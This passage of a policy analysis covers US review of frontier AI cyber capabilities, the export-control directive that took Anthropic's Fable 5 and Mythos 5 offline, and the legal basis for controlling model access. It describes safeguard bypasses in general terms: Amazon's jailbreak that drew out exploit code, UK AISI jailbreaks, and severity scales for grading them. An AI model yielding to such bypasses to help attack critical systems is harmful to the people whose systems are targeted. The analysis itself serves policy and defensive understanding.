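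The framework was still unpublished according to the most recent accounts, from October. Conner found on 13 October that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Later that month ONCD refused to release key documents.

### GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a review since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its own scale, and slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration. OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing.

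On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The next day Sam Altman called the administration's voluntary review a "productive process", as Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports. He said this in an interview with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, whose presence may have discouraged criticism.

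OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Officials had presented the framework to the companies thirty days earlier, on 4 August. Unless the review had started by then, the government had less than the full thirty-day window.

Astra shows that a leading developer will submit a very capable model and that a review need not delay a launch for long, but it does not show how well the framework works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, does not mention a federal review or a designation by the NSA. The "critical" label is OpenAI's own and may be stricter or looser than the government's classified threshold. Altman described no finding that changed the model.

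The order does not require anyone to announce a designation or a review, so the release of a later model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, does not reveal whether officials saw it before release. A public list of reviewed models would settle this without exposing anything about the tests or their results.

### How much should be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. Publishing tests that draw on secret methods would help the attackers the order is supposed to stop. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model on them, or tune it to score just below the threshold. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards managing risks more systematically. Tech Policy Press, which is critical of the framework, also accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

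But these reasons apply to the tests, not to most of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the White House has not claimed otherwise. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". An attacker would gain little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how a company can dispute a designation, or what makes a hospital eligible for early access. Secure storage details are more sensitive, but officials could redact them.

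A better defence of the secrecy is that the framework is voluntary and companies may speak more freely in private. CAISI's agreements are not fully public either, but each concerns one company that has read and signed its terms. The framework is supposed to apply to whoever builds the next covered model, including companies that officials did not invite in August.

Five Democratic senators sent their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) on 3 August, the day the White House confirmed that the framework was complete. Its nine questions include what the standards are for restricting a model, what role each agency plays, how a company could present evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would be a reasonable format for the framework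 too. They argued that customers who cannot predict when Washington will restrict American models will turn to Chinese ones.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but wanted the standards, structure and operational details made public. They also raised the main economic objection, that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument.

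The objection is persuasive on access to information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comment on the rules before they were final, and they can plan launches around them. A smaller developer with an unexpectedly capable model would have to find out from officials or the press whether the rules apply to it. The objection is weaker on regulatory burden, because many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and avoid the review and any resulting delay. Whether the framework favours incumbents overall depends on whether customers start to treat a government review as a mark of quality, which would put excluded companies at a disadvantage.

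Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have the most reason to worry about this. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what submitting one would mean. Some fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval. Others may catch up somewhat with the leading developers by skipping the review.

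Leaving out open models also creates a security problem. A developer can tighten a closed model's safeguards or withdraw it after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The weeks before release are therefore the only time when a test could still change who gets an open model. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American framework was never likely to reach them. American companies want to stay in the government's "good graces", but "China doesn't care about that", a source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

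Secrecy about trusted partners could also hide political favoritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a scenario in which officials give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did. It is also unclear whether foreign governments, including US allies, can qualify as partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

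### Proposals to strengthen the order

Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the classified tests and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. A screen based on computing power would be crude, catching some large models with modest cyber skills and missing small ones with excellent skills. But these mistakes would do little harm if the only consequence were a conversation with officials, and a company outside the August meeting would at least know when to contact the government.

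The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, published two proposals by Mingyan Liu on 9 October. Liu would keep the benchmark classified and leave the final decision with federal agencies. Liu's main complaint is that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert who could catch an error.

Liu's first proposal is that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and experience with both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu compares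 the arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme in which assessors examine a cloud service before officials decide whether to authorise it.

Liu admits that another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder problem, since the window is at most 30 days and the developer decides how much of it to offer. The centres don't need the developers' money, but their independence is limited because they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be better at catching a technical mistake than at resisting a director who wanted a particular answer. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, would go further and put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", she told Nolan's readers.

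The second, simpler proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. A water utility could then check whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it meets. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark and would not require a new law.

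## The export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Executive Order 14409 was issued. The agencies had not finished their classified tests, so there was no official threshold for either model. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department restricted both models under its export-control powers, which are much older than the order. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

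### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, and it decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

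Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials had made clear that they saw the release as the first test case for the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

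The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative, because a source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

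Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials talked to Anthropic for hours but could not get it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

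Both sides could be telling the truth, because Anthropic could have agreed to repair the fault while declining to take its product offline in the meantime. It could hardly have trained and tested a new safety classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to comply by the deadline was to withdraw the product, which it did not do.

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for all customers worldwide.

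### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but Anthropic cut off their access because it could not tell them apart from other users.

The letter covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China, and a company can estimate a customer's location from an internet connection or a billing address. But identifying foreign nationals inside the United States would have required checking citizenship, which Anthropic had no reliable way to do in real time.

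The order took effect immediately, and any answer the models gave to a foreign user after that could have been a violation. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked customers for proof of nationality, or kept serving American companies that could vouch for their staff. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Anthropic's older models stayed available because the letter did not mention them.

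The shutdown gave officials what they had asked for at 1 p.m. It is not publicly known whether they expected the letter to have that effect, but they had good reason to. The licence requirement for foreigners had the effect of a recall without the government having to order one.

### The dispute over the evidence

Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from people with a stake in how others see it. The two sides broadly agree that the researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the model then gave them security information it should have withheld.

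Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had given access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks described its source as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. But much of the officials' case was about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had "moved to fix or pause access".

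Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen as few, minor and already known. By 30 June it had compared Fable 5 with other models in more detail and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

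Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained, because the model had done work that defenders need it to do. Anthropic says testers at CAISI, part of the department that had issued the directive, examined the old safeguards and their replacement and agreed both sets were extraordinarily strong.

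The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side, although Anthropic ran it itself. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, the Amazon report did not demonstrate Mythos-level abilities. The technique might still have given access to those abilities, since the researchers may have stopped early. The comparison also doesn't address whatever the other five companies told officials.

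Anthropic describes the bypass as minor and says it reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. But in the list of blocked uses it published in July, Anthropic puts exploit development in a more serious category, "high-risk dual use". The 12 June statement did not mention the exploit code. A safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from writing exploits apparently failed at least once, even if an attacker could have got the result elsewhere.

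Officials had worries besides the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps for a few weeks. That reason would have applied even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak immediately. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan relay. Officials had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked.

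Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it. The jailbreak probably triggered the directive, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause, given the NSA's earlier lobbying.

### What the earlier tests had settled

Government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before the model's public release. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on the model card Anthropic released with Fable 5 to report that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, UK AISI extended it to longer tasks in which the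 model works on its own. This result is consistent with Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks only if the technique was limited in scope.

Anthropic knew before 9 June that skilled people could get past the safeguards, and it launched the model anyway. US officials did not object. Three days later, the model was taken off the market because of a different bypass. The bypass Amazon found may have been more serious than the one UK AISI found, but no public account compares them.

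The testers had access to the model and plenty of time with it, but nobody had agreed which findings would lead officials to delay or withdraw it. Hoefer makes this point about CAISI, which can already assess what models do with their safeguards removed. No published standard links particular findings to particular restrictions. The executive order did not provide one, because its threshold measures a model's capabilities, not how well its safeguards hold.

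Agreed criteria would have obliged officials to name the test that Fable 5 had failed, and Anthropic would have known what to repair. They might not have prevented the directive against Fable 5, because the NSA wanted controls anyway. Without such criteria, testing a model before release gives its developer little protection against a sudden order afterward. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. The voluntary testing agreements depend on that openness.

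### How severe must a jailbreak be to justify a recall?

If any bypass were enough to justify a recall, no frontier model could stay on sale. CNAS notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of trying. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

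That overstates what officials were proposing. They told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. A rule confined to models at that level would not affect most of the industry. It would still have to specify which bypasses of those models' guardrails matter. According to press accounts in June, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Vassilev's proof shows is impossible.

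Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide whether a model should be controlled. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether the model lets an adversary do materially more than other tools already allow. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. If officials used the second, Haiku 4.5's ability to write the same exploit was irrelevant.

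The case for the capability-based approach is that nobody can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The approach is also easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Its drawback is its breadth, since nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive.

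The incremental approach seems better for a recall. An unnecessary delay before release mostly sets the developer back some time, but a recall also takes the model away from people who rely on it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. If attackers can get the same help from a weaker model, a recall takes almost nothing from them but deprives defenders of a better tool. Officials can justify a recall only if the bypass gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere and a smaller step would not contain it. CNAS lists several smaller steps, from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to users with a verified identity, and puts cutting off the public last.

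### Anthropic's severity scale

On 30 June Anthropic proposed a system for grading jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It modelled the system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A fuller draft followed within days, under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The system has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

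An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

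The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Two invented cases show how this works. In the minor one, a student rewords a question that a model has refused, and the model points out a flaw in an old photo-gallery program that free scanning tools have detected for years. In the serious one, someone posts a short text on a public forum, and anyone who adds it to a request can get working attacks on bank, hospital and power-grid software, using flaws that no other tool can find.

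| Measure | Minor case | Grave case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools already find the flaw | 4, the maximum, because the model gives expert-level help available nowhere else |
| Breadth | Not scored | Top score, because it works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Top score, because it works at the first attempt and needs no skill |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Top score, because it is already public |
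| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The student's trick would be CJS-0 even if it were widely known and worked every time. The serious case resembles one of Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that example as CJS-4.

A jailbreak's level can also fall over time without any change in the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high on capability gain, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

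The scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5, though not ended it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass had no capability gain and was CJS-0. Officials described the bypass as opening the model's full cyber abilities, which would have meant high ratings for both capability gain and breadth. Before the model went offline, instead of two weeks afterwards, the two sides could then have tested whether weaker models could produce the same output.

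But the rule about zero capability gain makes the score depend on the incremental approach. An official who thinks the capability itself is the danger would have no reason to accept a CJS-0 rating as an answer. The scale also does not cover when a government should step in. Anthropic says it will start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but it does not tie any level to a recall.

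CNAS published a rival scale four days before Anthropic's post. Three of its measures are similar to Anthropic's, but Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent of "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks the model carries out on its own. Depth seems worth adding, because a model that stays jailbroken through a long task can do much more of an attacker's work. CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that developers would not be assessing their own products.

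Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern about self-grading and favors an independent standards group such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. It also warns against relying on a single score. CVSS scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and US agencies have stopped using them as the main basis for repair deadlines. A jailbreak could likewise be trivial in a customer-service chatbot but dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers.

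### The scale since July

Anthropic opened a reporting channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks alongside the draft. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the channel pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies about it. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

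Independent testers have started to compare safeguards across companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result does not show how strong the original safeguards were. The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the model's capabilities, so a cheap jailbreak of a model with modest cyber skills may be less dangerous than an expensive one of Mythos 5.

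In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four measures. The forum's members are still the companies whose models would be rated. The government has not said publicly whether it will use this scale or any other.

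## The legal basis for controlling access to a model

The Commerce Department needed legal authority to restrict Fable 5, however serious the jailbreak was. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach foreigners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on servers under Anthropic's control, and customers sent them questions and received answers. The main legal question is whether that exchange counts as exporting a model, and there is no public record of a court ruling on it.

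### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute governing exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It gives the President broad authority over these exports and has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

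The Act, in the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". For example, a machine tool is a commodity, the program that runs it is software, and the know-how for building it is technology. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction. Some items need one because they are on the Commerce Control List, others need one only for certain buyers or uses, and most everyday products don't need one.

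Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. The regulations treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company in Chicago that shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer on a temporary visa has exported them to France. This would not be an export if the engineer had a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under the Act.

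BIS usually announces a new licence requirement in a published rule, but the Act also lets it tell a single company, "individually by specific notice", that the company needs a licence. This notice, called an is-informed letter, takes effect without a public comment period, and the government does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The chip letters dealt with particular buyers or destinations, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

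A company that ignores such a letter risks heavy penalties. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every answer to a foreign user were a separate violation, a popular AI service could accumulate very large civil penalties within hours.

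### The two grounds in the letter

Commentators at first had to guess which law Commerce was using. Just Security suggested a power to control exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two other legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The first is Section 4817(b)(1) of the Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control the export of those the government has identified as essential to national security. The Secretary may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so the section allows the use of an is-informed letter.

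However, the power covers only technology that the government has already identified through the process set out in Section 4817(a) of the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The President leads this process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment.

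Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed this process. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) cites the wrong paragraph for the requirement, but the requirement exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered the question at a House hearing in July, when he said the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

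Kessler was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. He has a point about is-informed letters in general, because the Act tells Commerce to consult those departments but does not require their formal approval. Under Section 4817, however, Commerce could impose an interim control on frontier models only if the government had already identified them through the statutory process.

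The other ground, Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not depend on that process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence for "specific exports" of any item covered by the regulations if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with other countries under embargoes or terrorism-related controls. Lutnick warned of this risk in his letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report.

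The rule covers both uses and users. A "military-intelligence end use" means only making, operating or maintaining military equipment for an intelligence unit, so hacking a bank with Mythos 5 would not obviously qualify. A "military-intelligence end user" is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, whatever it does with the item. The government would probably rely on the end-user definition.

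BIS reviews licence applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied to serve a hospital in France, officials would have assumed at the outset that they should refuse.

For either ground to support what Commerce did, it needs three premises:

1. A model is a controlled "technology", or at least an item that the regulations cover.
2. A foreign person who uses the model through an online interface receives an export.
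3. The risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the model justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person.

### Is a model controlled technology?

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest, by controlling the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

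In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. He considers weights the best fit for export law, but a control on them would miss almost everyone the June letter was meant to stop.

| What is controlled | Does it fit the definition of technology? | Who would need a licence to receive it? |
|---|---|---|
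| Weights | Yes, probably | Foreign employees of the developer who handle them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as exploit code | Arguably, if they are needed to develop or use a controlled cyber tool | Foreign users who receive those outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because the user gets answers and not the model | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs. Mayer Brown points out that it also did not identify any controlled item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use. This gap is significant because information counts as technology only in relation to some other item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have been chosen with AI models in mind.

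Commerce could instead treat the models as software. It would then not need to name a related item, but it could not use Section 4817, which covers only technology. It would also have trouble controlling access by users inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations expressly exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Someone who types questions into Fable 5 receives neither source code nor object code.

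The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, and Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The company would find the argument awkward to make directly, because no customer ever received a copy of Fable 5. But it is a good reply if the government claims that using a model is the same as receiving it, because by that definition Anthropic had given Fable 5 to the general public three days before the letter arrived. The reply would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

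### Is remote use an export?

BIS's own advisory opinions are the main obstacle to this premise. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown writes that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. Under the rule, a release of technology has to reveal something about it, so seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". Users of Fable 5 never saw its weights, architecture or source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

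The government could reply that access can turn into possession through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to the way skilled engineers can, with much effort, turn object code back into something like source code. It argues that if this possibility does not make object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model one either.

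The comparison with reverse engineering is imperfect, because distillation may transfer far more of a model's value than reverse engineering usually does. But distillation requires asking the model a large number of questions. The risk of distillation could therefore justify limits on heavy automated use by unidentified customers, but it would do little to justify cutting off a single foreign employee who uses the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet work.

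In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat it as a sign that BIS lacks this power under current law. The bill alone is weak evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The evidence is stronger when combined with three opinions in which BIS reached the same conclusion.

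BIS may change its interpretation, but Lutnick did not explain a change in his June letter. He cited the relevant laws without saying why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

The new interpretation would also affect many companies besides Anthropic. Many businesses connect AI models to their own software, so employees may use Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a business could itself make a deemed export whenever its software passed a foreign employee's request to the model. The business would have to know the nationality of its staff and contractors and trace every tool that might call a restricted model.

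### Can a risk from a few countries justify a control on everyone?

A reasonable argument for a broad control is that a Chinese intelligence officer might gain access through a front company in Canada or with a stolen password, and Anthropic would see only an ordinary customer. Section 744.22(b) covers "diversion" as well as direct sales because military buyers use intermediaries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

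But the firm also describes a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, as "without precedent". The rule authorises a licence requirement for specific exports, and a requirement covering all exports of the model does not seem specific. Under the deemed-export rule, a French engineer's use of the model in Chicago is at most an export to France, which is not on the list of countries. Commerce would have to believe that there was an unacceptable risk of the model passing from that engineer to, say, Russian military intelligence, and believe the same about foreign users everywhere.

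Under the Reform Act, officials should also use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and tailor them to serious threats. When setting the level of a control under Section 4817, they must consider which countries are already under restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. A temporary block on customers whose identity Anthropic could not verify would have fitted these instructions much better than a rule based on nationality. The nationality rule also allowed an American working for a foreign intelligence service to use the model.

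The government has not published the evidence behind its finding. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI may have judged the models too risky to share with foreigners, even though Anthropic says CAISI's testers praised the safeguards.

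### The best case for the government

The government could start from the statute's wording, which is broader than that of the regulations. Under the Act, "export" *includes* sending an item abroad and releasing technology to a foreign person, and "technology" *includes* necessary information. Courts often read "includes" as introducing examples rather than a complete list. The Act also lists disruption of critical infrastructure, the harm officials feared from Mythos-class models, among the harms that export controls are meant to prevent.

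A court might also care more about what a foreign user receives than about how it arrives. If an American engineer emailed instructions for a cyberattack to a foreign intelligence service, few people would object to calling that an export of technology. On Rozenshtein's account, a model's answer with the same content could qualify too. Nobody can tell in advance which answers will be dangerous, so if the filters are unreliable, the only sure safeguard is to block every answer. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the practical side of this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that officials should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

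Harvard Law Review objects that answers the model has not yet written are only "potential" technology. This objection seems a little too simple, since BIS routinely requires licences for exports that have not happened yet. The government's bigger problem is factual, because a precautionary ban on everything makes sense only if the filters had failed badly, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that they had not.

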